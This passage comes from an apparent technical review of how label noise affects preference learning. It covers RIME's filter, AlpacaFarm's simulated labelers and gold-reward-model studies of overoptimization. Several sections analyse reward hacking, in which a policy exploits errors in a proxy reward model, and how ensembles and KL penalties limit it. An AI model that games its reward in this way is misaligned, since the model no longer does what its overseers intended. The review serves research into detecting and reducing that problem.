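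The main counterexample is Walker, where RIME earned 813.9 with 20% errors that depended on embedding similarity and 633.1 with 20% uniform flips. Li and colleagues explain a similar pattern for raw distance: similar segments usually have similar rewards, so a wrong answer does little harm. But the Walker difference is only about two standard errors, and the uniform baseline looks low. With as many labels on Walker, RIME earned 894 at 20% flips and 741 at 30% in Cheng and colleagues' runs, but 633 and 363 in Li and colleagues' runs. Until someone explains this gap, the Walker results are weak evidence that structured errors can be less harmful than uniform ones.

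For the magnitude hybrid, Li and colleagues tried several values of α and picked one for each combination of locomotion task and error rate, with choices ranging from 0.1 to 0.9. If they kept the values that hurt RIME most, chance alone would have made the hybrid's errors look more harmful.

### Margin errors are harsher than Boltzmann-rational ones

The margin labeler gets every near-tie wrong, which is much worse than guessing, so its errors are a poor model of people who struggle with close comparisons. A Boltzmann-rational labeler errs on at most half of its answers to near-ties.

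Suppose the gaps between segments are spread evenly and both labelers mislabel 10% of all pairs. The margin labeler mislabels every pair in the closest tenth, while the Boltzmann-rational labeler mislabels about 42% of those pairs and makes its other errors on pairs with wider gaps. Collecting more labels would not correct the margin labeler's errors, so they are systematic, like those of a boundedly rational labeler.

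The margin also comes from the learned reward model, not the true reward. Early in training, the model may predict similar rewards for two segments that differ greatly in quality, and the margin labeler will then get an easy comparison wrong. In effect, its errors fall where correct labels would most improve the model. RIME's collapse shows that a filter can fail against this pattern of errors, but it doesn't show that RIME would fail with a person who guesses on hard questions. A Boltzmann-rational labeler with matched error rates would have been a closer test, but Li and colleagues did not include one.

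### RIME against methods without a filter

Li and colleagues also tested PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, which have no mechanism for detecting wrong labels. The table shows their returns on HalfCheetah at a 40% error rate.

| Method | Uniform flips | Similarity, raw distance | Margin | Raw-distance hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIME | 309 | 270 | 2.2 | 0.04 |
| RUNE | 296 | 206 | 211 | 240 |
| PEBBLE | 234 | 231 | 188 | 280 |
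| SURF | 71 | 93 | 171 | 73 |

RIME has the highest average under uniform flips and the lowest under margin and hybrid errors. Its lead over RUNE under uniform flips is negligible, but its deficit under margin errors is more than four standard errors. A researcher who tested only on uniform flips would have missed this failure.

The methods without a filter lost much less performance when margin errors replaced uniform flips, so the filter probably contributed to RIME's collapse. A plausible explanation is that wrong labels on uncertain pairs pass the filter and teach the model a false order. Once the model predicts that order with high confidence, the filter starts rejecting correct labels that contradict it, and may even reverse them.

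Each method has its own reward model, so under margin and hybrid errors the four methods receive wrong answers on different pairs, even though the error rate is the same. This complicates the comparison.

Li and colleagues tested eight error types, including uniform flips, at four error rates. They report that RIME was not the best method in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. If four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first in 75% of cases, so RIME did better than that on Walker and Quadruped but worse on HalfCheetah.

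The final returns in the paper's tables are even more favorable to RIME. By that measure, RIME did not come first in 26 of 32 cases on HalfCheetah (81%), 16 on Walker (50%) and 9 on Quadruped (28%). The paper's assessment may instead be based on the learning curves as a whole. By either measure, filtering remained useful on Quadruped, and the strongest evidence against it comes from HalfCheetah, where RIME never came first under margin or hybrid errors.

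### Vision-language models as labelers

Li and colleagues also replaced the formulas with Qwen2.5-VL, a 2025 family of models that take images and text as input. The model chose which of two images was closer to the goal. The researchers therefore did not design its mistakes, but they could still use the true reward to identify wrong answers.

In CartPole, the agent must balance a pole on a moving cart, and returns closer to zero are better. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, gave the wrong answer 45.8% of the time. An agent trained on its labels still earned a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for an agent trained on labels flipped uniformly at random at the same rate.

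Most of the wrong answers compared poles at nearly the same angle. This helps because the labels for clearly different poles can still be reliable. If the model labeled near-identical pairs at random and all other pairs correctly, an error rate of 45.8% would mean that about 92% of the pairs were near-identical and the remaining 8% were all labeled correctly. Under uniform flips at the same rate, every label has only a 54% chance of being correct, even when one pole is upright and the other has fallen.

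The larger models do not show the same advantage. The 32-billion-parameter model mislabeled 7% of pairs, and the agent trained on its labels earned −158, compared with −22 with uniform flips. The 72-billion-parameter model mislabeled 0.8%, and its agent earned −46, compared with −23. Li and colleagues ran the larger models with only one random seed, so these reversals could be due to chance.

They also tried a harder task, in which a robot arm must push a ball into a goal. The models mislabeled 30% to 46% of pairs, and no agent learned the task from their labels or from uniformly flipped labels. Some errors again involved similar images, but in one example the model missed a ball that was already in the goal. Poor visibility can therefore cause mistakes even on pairs with a large difference in true reward. Neither a labeler that errs on similar images nor a Bradley-Terry labeler would reproduce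 such mistakes.

### Defenses against structured errors

A researcher who knows which pairs are likely to be mislabeled can simply discard their labels before training. Li and colleagues tested this on Walker with similarity errors by discarding the labels on the most similar pairs. When they discarded a share equal to the known error rate, the agent consistently beat ordinary RIME. Keeping only the least similar half also helped at error rates of 30% and 40%. With real labelers, however, a researcher would first have to find out what makes them err.

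*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the filter more reliable by training three reward models at once. Each model selects the 60% of labels on which it has the lowest loss and passes them to another model for training, so that no model just confirms its own mistakes. The agent also receives one to three expert demonstrations. On Button Press with 40% of labels flipped, PEBBLE failed completely. Exchanging labels raised the success rate to about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%.

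TREND also beat RIME when both had the same demonstrations, but only under uniform flips. Its one test on structured errors used labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 vision-language model that erred on 36.4% of pairs in a drawer-opening task. On that task, TREND succeeded about 90% of the time, against 40% for a method with a demonstration but no filter. On two other tasks, where error rates reached 50%, TREND did poorly too. Li and colleagues could not include TREND in their comparison because its code was not public. Since TREND also keeps labels with a low loss, wrong answers on near-ties could pass its filter as they pass RIME's. For language models, *CleanRM* (2026) uses a few labels known to be correct to estimate how likely each of the others is to be wrong.

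Another approach is to ask the labeler fewer hard questions. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) used a labeler that answers at random when the two segments come from episodes with nearly equal returns. With disagreement sampling, which RIME uses, this labeler could tell the segments apart in only 24% to 36% of pairs in four locomotion tasks. It guessed on the rest, so roughly 32% to 38% of its answers would have been wrong.

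S-EPOA first teaches the agent a range of distinct behaviors and then favors pairs whose expected returns differ. This raised the share of distinguishable pairs to between 29% and 48%, and S-EPOA outperformed RIME and three other methods in most tasks. Cleaner labels explain only part of the gain, because S-EPOA also learned faster than the other methods when the labeler made no errors.

Mu, Hu and colleagues (*CLARIFY*, 2025) applied the same idea to a fixed set of recorded behavior. They object that RIME assumes random errors, whereas people struggle mainly with similar segments. Their simulated labeler skips near-ties instead of guessing, so it tests how often a method asks questions that get skipped, but not whether the method still works when answers are wrong. On the Sweep Into task, 69% of CLARIFY's questions were clear enough to answer, compared with 26% for a method based on disagreement.

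RIME's thresholds can also help decide which pairs to send to a more accurate labeler. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) took initial labels from a model that scores how well an image matches a written goal. They kept or reversed the labels that RIME's rules could settle and sent some of the uncertain pairs to an accurate labeler. On Meta-World tasks, this matched PEBBLE with 50% to 80% fewer accurate labels, and choosing the pairs at random worked less well. The reduction could be smaller if the accurate labeler were a person, because people may also find the uncertain pairs hard to judge.

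## AlpacaFarm: less noisy labels and a reversed ranking

In robot control, adding errors to a simulated labeler's answers can change which algorithm looks best. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found a case with language models where removing errors had the same effect. They trained the same methods on labels from people, from a noisy simulator and from a single GPT-4 prompt. The GPT-4 labels agreed with human judgments about as often as another person would, but they produced a ranking of methods that contradicted the human one. The models are now far out of date, but the design still matters because it tests whether a simulator leads to the same conclusions as human labelers, as well as whether its individual answers match theirs.

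### Thirteen labelers and a coin toss

Every method in AlpacaFarm starts from LLaMA 7B, a small language model that Dubois and colleagues first trained on 10,000 example answers. Labelers then compared pairs of this model's answers to another 10,000 instructions. AlpacaFarm measures success by the win rate, the share of 805 test instructions on which an evaluator prefers the trained model's answer to one from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

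The simulator uses 13 prompted labelers to imitate a group of crowdworkers. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use Davinci003. Their prompts differ in format and in the number of worked examples, and two of them ask for long or short answers. For each comparison, the simulator draws one labeler from this pool. It also replaces half of the training labels with fair coin tosses, which flips 25% of them. The evaluator is the same pool without the flips.

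AlpacaFarm has no numerical true reward. The pool's preferences serve as the reference instead, and the flips are errors relative to them.

Dubois and colleagues compared this simulator with a single GPT-4 prompt at temperature 0, which removes random variation from the model's output, and with 16 crowdworkers. They chose these workers from 34 candidates for agreeing with the researchers on more than 70% of test questions. They later dropped one worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, so the human group was selected to a small degree for agreement with GPT-4.

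### Agreement and variance

A common test of a simulated labeler is how often it agrees with people. Dubois and colleagues also measured variance, which they define as how often one label contradicts the majority of three others from the same source.

| Labeler | Agreement with human majority | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 66% | 0.35 |
| Pool without flips | 65% | 0.26 |
| Pool with 25% flips | about 58% | 0.43 |
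| Single GPT-4 prompt | at least 65% | 0.10 |

The 58% follows from the flip rate, since 0.75 × 65% + 0.25 × 35% = 57.5%. The noisy pool is the worst of these labelers if judged by agreement alone. AlpacaFarm argues that it represents people no less faithfully than the pool without flips, because the flips favor neither answer and leave the underlying preferences unchanged. A program that always gave the human majority's answer would score 100% on agreement but would be far more consistent than any person.

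Dubois and colleagues mainly tested whether methods rank in the same order when trained and evaluated entirely in simulation as when trained and evaluated entirely with people. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.98. This figure includes four models that they did not train, such as GPT-4, which differ so much in quality that almost any evaluator would order them correctly. Without those four, the correlation is 0.94 and is computed from the six models below. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

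| Method | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Example answers only, 52,000 | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Example answers only, 10,000 | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |

Expert iteration trains the model on the winners of best-of-n sampling, and binary FeedME trains it on the preferred answer from each labeled pair. Only the two models trained without preferences change order between the columns. The four methods that used preferences have the same order in both, which would happen by chance 1 time in 24.

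This is good evidence, but it comes from few methods. Two others, Quark and binary reward conditioning, did badly during development, so Dubois and colleagues never tested them with people. The study therefore could not have detected a method that works with people but fails in the simulator.

The ranking also transferred from simulated to human labels better than the settings did. The best KL penalty for PPO was 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. Dubois and colleagues attribute the difference to a change in the scale of the proxy reward. Label flips probably contributed to that change, because at AlpacaFarm's flip rate they limit the reward gap that the model can learn for a single pair to 1.10.

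### Win rates that rise and then fall

The three sets of labels differed most in their effects as training continued. Dubois and colleagues ran PPO for more steps, raised the number of answers in best-of-n sampling and expert iteration, and tracked both the proxy reward and the win rate.

With human labels, the win rate rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. This is overoptimization, which happens when the policy begins to exploit errors in the reward model. The noisy simulator reproduced the pattern. PPO peaked after 40 to 80 of 390 steps, and best-of-n sampling worked best with about 16 answers.

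With the GPT-4 labels, win rates kept rising, so a researcher relying on them would conclude that it is safe to optimize much longer than it really is. Best-of-1024 also looked much better than PPO, whereas people preferred PPO. The two results are connected. A comparison tends to favor whichever method was pushed furthest if more optimization always helps, but when win rates peak and then fall, the better method is the one with the higher peak.

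Calling this a "reversal" overstates how certain the human ranking is. PPO led best-of-n by 4.4 points in the human ranking, or about 1.8 standard errors, and by only 1.8 points in the noisy simulator. The results are stronger evidence that the GPT-4 labels exaggerated the benefits of best-of-1024 than that PPO is the better method.

### Flips against variety

Unlike the single prompt, the noisy simulator flips some labels and uses a pool of varied labelers. Dubois and colleagues separated the two effects by testing best-of-n sampling with each combination. The win rate kept rising without flips, whether the labels came from the single prompt or the pool. With flips, it eventually fell even for the single prompt, and the effect was strongest when they combined flips with the pool. Most of the overoptimization therefore came from the flips.

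AlpacaFarm also tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced overoptimization. The simulator's win rates fall partly because AlpacaFarm chose a flip rate that made them fall, so their resemblance to the human curves is not an independent check on the simulator.

If all pairs are equally hard, flipping about 12% of labels, rather than 25%, would have matched the human variance of 0.35. Under this assumption, the pool's variance of 0.26 means that each label from the pool matches the pool's usual answer 80% of the time. Flipping 25% of labels reduces this to 65% and raises the variance to 0.43, the value that Dubois and colleagues measured.

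At 17.5%, the pool's variance would be about 0.39, above the human value. If that test used the pool, the simulated labels were less consistent than human ones but still produced no overoptimization. In that case, human labels must differ from the simulated ones in more than the amount of randomness. For example, people may make recurring mistakes that teach the reward model a false pattern, and independent flips would not reproduce this.

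Label noise is only one possible cause of overoptimization, and a small dataset is another. On close pairs, a label with a 25% chance of being flipped carries a quarter as much information as a clean one, so flipping has an effect similar to shrinking the dataset from 10,000 labels to 2,500. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) trained a small proxy reward model on 20,000 relabeled AlpacaFarm pairs and found that PPO overoptimized it earlier than a proxy trained on a larger dataset. The paper attributes this to the proxy's lower accuracy, and the lower accuracy to the small dataset.

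Dubois and colleagues tested only uniform flips, so their experiment shows that the amount of noise matters but not whether its form matters too. The crowdworkers marked one answer as only slightly better in about 18% of their labels. If their errors were concentrated on those pairs, a Bradley-Terry labeler with a matched error rate would have imitated them more closely than uniform flips did.

### The faithful simulator trained a worse model

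A developer might also deploy the model trained on simulated labels, rather than use the simulator to choose a method and then retrain on human labels. Dubois and colleagues tested this by having people judge PPO models trained on each set of labels.

| Training labels for PPO | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| Human | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| Pool with 25% flips | 43% |

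The model trained on GPT-4 labels was better, even though those labels had given the wrong ranking of methods. Its 7-point lead is nearly three standard errors, but the comparison includes only one trained model of each kind. Dubois and colleagues describe a trade-off between how faithful a simulator is and how well the models trained on its labels perform. A researcher choosing between methods needs labels that cause the same problems as human labels, but those problems make the labels worse for a developer who wants a good model.

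Noise is probably only part of the explanation. In simulation, PPO had gained 10 points over the starting model, but people saw no improvement, so the pool and the crowdworkers must have preferred somewhat different answers. When Dubois and colleagues compared majorities of four labels, the pool's majority differed from the crowdworkers' on 35% to 38% of pairs. If all pairs were equally hard, two separate groups of four people would disagree on about 29%, so the remaining difference is modest. PPO can still exploit it, because it searches for answers that score well with the pool.

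Other work suggests that a good source of training labels need not be the most capable or humanlike one. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) used labels from a model with 125 million parameters to train models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. The results matched or exceeded those from human labels.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a larger model on AlpacaFarm's published labels. The model averaged 56.2 on a set of automatic benchmarks when trained on the human labels and 56.9 when trained on the GPT-4 labels, compared with 56.8 before training. The GPT-4 dataset was twice as large, so this small difference is weak evidence about the quality of the labels.

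### The labeler and the evaluator changed together

The comparison behind the reversed ranking is confounded because, in the GPT-4 condition, the same prompt labeled the training data and evaluated the results. If GPT-4's judgments are biased, for example toward a certain style, the reward model can learn that bias and the evaluator will then reward it. The rising curves could therefore reflect this shared bias as well as cleaner labels.

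In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) used one model in both roles, partly to reduce concerns about overoptimization. They note that the win rate then essentially measures how well a model follows the evaluator's preferences.

However, a shared judge can't be the only cause, because crowdworkers also supplied both the labels and the evaluations in the human condition, and those win rates still fell. The experiment with flips supports the same conclusion. If Dubois and colleagues evaluated it with the pool throughout, as in their main simulation, the runs that used the pool for training differed only in the flips.

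Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in existing preference datasets and had GPT-4 judge the trained models at every noise level. With 20% of the labels flipped, DPO's win rate fell from 86.0% to 83.5% on helpfulness and from 71.0% to 69.5% on harmlessness. Flips can therefore harm a model even when the evaluator stays the same, but these win rates don't show whether flips cause overoptimization or change the ranking of PPO and best-of-n sampling. To settle the ranking, people would have to judge both methods after training on the GPT-4 labels, but the transfer test covered only PPO.

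### What later papers took from AlpacaFarm

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) repeated the double test with two new methods that retrain the reward model on the policy's own answers. The methods' simulated win rates were 49.1% and 50.2%, and their human win rates were 56.5% and 57.4%. Both methods beat the published PPO results in simulation and in human evaluation, and the ranking was the same in both. But the better method led PPO by only 2.3 points in the human evaluation, which is within the margin of error. Lang and colleagues then skipped human evaluation on two other test sets because the simulated and human rankings had matched on the first.

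Other work has also applied the 25% flip rate beyond the group of crowdworkers for which Dubois and colleagues designed it. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) adopts it "to more closely model real-world data distributions". *PORT* (2026) still tests on AlpacaFarm, but with a gold reward model and a 30% flip rate.

Neither rate applies to all preference data. Zhang and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 40% of pairs in open datasets may be mislabeled, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 6% for one common dataset and 1.4% for another. It also argues that errors are more common on complex or ambiguous prompts, a pattern that uniform flips don't reproduce.

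Some rankings do hold across sources of labels. Ivison and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on five datasets: two with human labels, two with synthetic labels and one based on votes from a website. PPO had the higher average on all five, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. In AlpacaFarm, the two methods tied at 46.8% in simulation, and Dubois and colleagues did not test DPO with people.

### Checking newer language-model labelers

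Many researchers still check simulated labelers only by their agreement with human judgments. *PanicToCalm* (2025), which trains a counseling agent, reports that GPT-4o matched the majority of three experts on 88% of 50 pairs. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) imitates individual evaluators by showing a model examples of their past judgments. The examples raised the model's accuracy from 45.2% to 48.0% on harmlessness and from 49.6% to 51.0% on helpfulness, where random answers would score 33.3%. These figures don't measure whether the labeler would lead a researcher to the right method.

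Other studies also compare rankings, but they mostly test simulators as evaluators, not as sources of training labels. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), people and an automatic judge favored the same side in all six comparisons between training setups. *EIBench* (2026) ranks models on how well they manage the emotions of a simulated user, with two language models as simulators. Each simulator gave its own model a higher score. This kind of bias makes it risky to use the same model as both labeler and evaluator. The simulators' rankings correlated with a human ranking at 0.82 and 0.70.

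In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these comparisons. They asked 530 people to rank four chatbots after talking to them, and had GPT-4o simulate each person. In one version, GPT-4o read the person's real conversations and ranked the chatbots. In the other, it talked to the chatbots itself before ranking them. The table shows how well each version predicted a person's favorite and how closely its overall scores for the chatbots matched the human ones.

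| Source of ranking | Correct favorite | Correlation of overall scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, real conversations | 40.1% | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.98 |
| The same person, from their ratings | 68.8% | not applicable |

Random guessing would pick the favorite 25% of the time, so both versions were poor at predicting individuals, though they predicted the overall result well. The version that was given real conversations predicted individuals better but swapped the top two chatbots. The other version ranked all four correctly. The swap matters little because people's own rankings did not clearly separate the top two.

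Averaging can also hide large biases. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it chose the chatbot in the first position 44.9% of the time and the one in the last position 7.2% of the time, while people chose each position between 23% and 29% of the time. Kirk and colleagues randomized the order, so this bias did not favor any one chatbot.

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) found that simulated and human users led to different conclusions about two algorithms that learn a user's writing style from edits to article summaries. With GPT-4o as the user, both algorithms beat a version without personalization after one edited summary and then stopped improving. With 30 people, only the algorithm that keeps a written list of preferences improved over time. Gröner and Chiou hesitate to call it better, because only eight people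 used it and all of them seemed to edit mainly by deleting sentences.

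## Overoptimization curves measured with gold reward models

In AlpacaFarm's simulations, continued optimization lowered win rates only when the training labels contained random flips. Experiments with a gold reward model can test this more precisely, because every answer has a numerical true reward. Three studies of overoptimization used this design with different labelers. One used noiseless labels, another added uniform flips, and the most recent compared noiseless and Bradley-Terry labels on the same pairs.

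### Two curves from noiseless labels

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) designed the experiment that later studies copied. Their 6-billion-parameter gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

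The gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to each method:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- PPO: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α controls the early gain and β controls the later decline. Setting each derivative to zero shows that the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β), and the PPO curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a height of β times that d.

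For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it with n up to 60,000. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, but they found no equally clean pattern for the number of labels.

They also tried sampling the labels at random instead of always choosing the higher score, but this gave "noisier results", according to a one-sentence footnote, so they kept the noiseless labeler.

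Noiseless labels have no finite pseudo-true reward, as the econometrics section explained, so the scale of a proxy's scores depends on details of training. Gao and colleagues therefore rescaled each proxy after the experiments so that it best predicted soft labels, which reflect how confident the gold model is in each preference. The rescaling can't change the best-of-n gold curve, because it preserves the order of the answers, and it probably made no difference to PPO.

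The proxy's scale affects the gap between the proxy and gold curves, which Gao and colleagues partly attribute to selection for random error. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed error, then each extra point of proxy score brings Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(error)] points of gold score on average. With equal variances, that is half a point. An estimate of this share depends on the proxy's scale, which in turn depends on the probabilities chosen as soft labels.

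In this simple model, the gold score never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline they observed to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after added length no longer improves the answers.

### How noise can bring the peak into view

Label noise can determine whether an experiment shows any decline in the gold score, even if noise isn't the underlying cause. Suppose β is 0.15 and noise lowers α from 1 to 0.6. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score then peaks at n ≈ 150 instead of n ≈ 180,000. A researcher who stops at n = 12,500 would see the score still rising if α is 1, but if α is 0.6, it would already have fallen from its peak of 0.60 to 0.48.

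Gao and colleagues found overoptimization with noiseless labels, but it did not appear in AlpacaFarm's noise-free simulations. This may be because Gao and colleagues used much smaller reward models and much larger values of n in best-of-n sampling.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) trained proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, with either none or 25% of the labels flipped. Overoptimization appeared in some runs, and for those they located the n at which the true reward peaked.

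Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the average true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction or turns exactly once as n grows. This is too strong as stated. Suppose the true reward is 0 for answers below the 50th percentile of proxy score, 1 from the 50th to the 99th, 0 from the 99th to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. The average true reward is then 0.49 at n = 1, 0.92 at n = 5, 0.10 at n = 1,000 and almost 1 at n = 100,000, so it turns twice. The curve has at most one peak if average true reward first rises and then falls as the proxy score increases. Under that condition, changing the noise model can move the peak but can't add a second one.

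### Random flips and the benefit of ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether several proxy reward models are safer to optimize than one. They trained five on the same labels with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways:

- Mean optimization uses the average score.
- Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score.
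- Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a penalty from the average when the five models disagree.

The gold model was AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences. It labeled answers to 46,000 prompts. Coste and colleagues ran the experiments with the original labels and again with 25% flipped.

Coste and colleagues chose a 25% flip rate to imitate human annotators, who agree with each other 60% to 75% of the time. But two annotators who each flip 25% of their answers independently agree only 62.5% of the time. Agreement of 75% would require a flip rate of about 15%, so the experiment represents the noisier end of the human range. They also mention in an appendix that they had trouble observing best-of-n overoptimization without flips. The flip rate therefore helped produce the problem that the ensembles were meant to solve, as it had in AlpacaFarm.

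The table shows results for proxies with 44 million parameters. The win rates compare the gold scores of answers obtained by selection or training with the uncertainty-weighted ensemble against those obtained with a single proxy.

| Result | No flips | 25% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n: improvement in final gold score from ensembles | up to about 30% | up to about 75% |
| Best-of-n: ensemble win rate | 57.2% ± 0.9 | 58.2% ± 1.0 |
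| Best-of-n: overoptimization with the mean score | no | yes |
| PPO: ensemble win rate | 60.2% ± 3.4 | 63.0% ± 3.1 |

Ensembles look more than twice as useful with noisy labels when measured by percentage improvement, but their benefit hardly changes when measured by win rate. One possible reason is that flips lower the single proxy's score, which is the base of the percentage. For example, an ensemble that adds 0.3 points improves a single-proxy score of 1.0 by 30% and a score of 0.4 by 75%. Proxy size mattered more than flips. With 25% flips, the best-of-n win rate was 58.2% for proxies with 44 million parameters and 73.8% for proxies with 1.3 billion.

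Flipping labels also changed which ensemble methods seemed adequate. With noiseless labels, all three methods prevented best-of-n overoptimization, so a researcher could have recommended the simple average. With 25% of labels flipped, the average no longer prevented it, but the two more cautious methods still did.

For PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it on their own. Combining them with a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with little loss in gold score, both with and without label flips. With label flips, a single proxy reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered its final gold score.

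Coste and colleagues repeated the comparison with 35% of the labels flipped, and ensembles again improved performance and reduced overoptimization. This is a severe test because, on close pairs, 46,000 labels with 35% flipped carry about as much information as 4,100 clean ones. Cautious ensembles thus ranked above single proxies at all three noise levels, but all the errors were uniform flips.

### Errors that an average can't remove

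An ensemble helps most when its members make different mistakes. If five models have errors of equal variance, and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, the error of their average has (1 + 4ρ)/5 of the variance of a single model's error. That is 20% when the errors are independent and 92% when ρ = 0.9.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the proxies are unbiased estimates of the gold reward, the gold reward achieved by optimizing an ensemble of n proxies approaches the best attainable value at a rate of 1/√n. But proxies built from the same base model may share errors, which a larger ensemble doesn't remove.

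An ensemble can probably reduce the errors caused by random label flips. Coste and colleagues trained their five models on the same labels, but the models disagreed much more at the start of PPO when those labels contained flips, so they had evidently learned different things from the flipped labels. The models would be more likely to all learn the same mistake from a recurring human bias, such as a preference for long answers.

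*Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested ensembles on human preference data and reached a less favorable conclusion. Ensembles reduced exploitation of reward model errors but did not prevent several of the exploits the researchers examined. This fits the idea that random flips make ensembles look better than human errors would, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) took labels from the gold model that Coste and colleagues used and described no added noise. They collected new labels and retrained in each of four rounds, with 1,000 instructions per round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero when they optimized far enough, so small datasets can lead to severe overoptimization even without flipped labels. Later rounds reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it.

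Averaging the reward models from successive rounds gave no significant advantage over using the latest one when the models had 70 million parameters. Ensembles compared more favorably at 160 million parameters. These ensembles combined models trained on different datasets, so the result doesn't directly contradict Coste and colleagues.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* includes a test without a gold reward model. The researchers trained a reward model on an existing preference dataset, then had GPT-4o compare policies optimized against it with the starting model. Ordinary PPO won 51% of comparisons after 79 steps and 47% after 158. With a worst-case ensemble, the figures were 53% and 52%. The paper's own method, which penalizes answers unlike the reward model's training data, won 58% and 62%. It also did best in the paper's gold-model experiments,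 both with and without 15% of the preference labels flipped, although flipping labels lowered the gold reward of every algorithm.

Uniform flips remain the usual choice in this literature. *InfoRM* (2024) copied the 25% rate, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls flipping a fixed share of pairs a standard protocol. These experiments vary the share of wrong labels but keep every pair equally likely to be mislabeled.

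### Why one upper bound covers every labeler

Aouad and colleagues used Bradley-Terry noise instead. In their law, the gain in gold reward grows as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL limit. The law describes how reward depends on the number of labels, which Gao and colleagues had been unable to determine.

If gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, an inequality from information theory limits the gain to at most K/t + ts²/2 for every positive t. This upper bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/s, where it equals s√(2K).

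The number of labels sets the other limit. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the labels give no information about the rest. If a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the policy can at best find the highest-reward answer among about 2pM candidates. On average, the best of that many normal draws is at most s√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

The same limits would apply even to a policy given the exact gold reward of every answer in the dataset, so the bound holds for any simulated labeler whose labels depend only on the options' rewards and independent random noise.

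The labels do affect whether a policy can come close to this bound. The proof uses a set of about √(2M) answers in which every pair is compared. Noiseless labels give the complete order. With Bradley-Terry labels, the policy ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win, and the errors average out as the set grows.

This averaging argument is weak at realistic dataset sizes. At the noise level of the experiment described below, the proof's upper bound on the reward lost to errors falls below one standard deviation only with far more than 10^30 comparisons. The experiment also put each answer in only one pair, so errors about an answer could not average out over repeated comparisons, and the reward model had to learn from similar answers instead. The theory therefore did not settle whether the law would hold with 300,000 noisy labels.

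### Noiseless and Bradley-Terry labels on the same pairs

Aouad and colleagues trained ten proxies for each setting on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192. They then repeated the experiment with the same initial weights, order of comparisons and evaluation answers, changing only the labels. Switching to Bradley-Terry labels at β = 1 changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels.

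They fitted the peak rewards with the predicted form, a + b√log M, and with three alternatives: log M, √M and M. They also replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, an idealized form of KL-penalized reinforcement learning that gives higher-scoring answers more weight. The table shows how well the predicted form fitted and whether a statistical test could distinguish it from log M.

| Proxy and method | Labels | R² for √log M | p-value against log M |
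|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, best-of-n | Noiseless | 0.992 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 billion, best-of-n | Bradley-Terry | 0.951 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 billion, tilting | Noiseless | 0.991 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 billion, tilting | Bradley-Terry | 0.947 | 0.71 |
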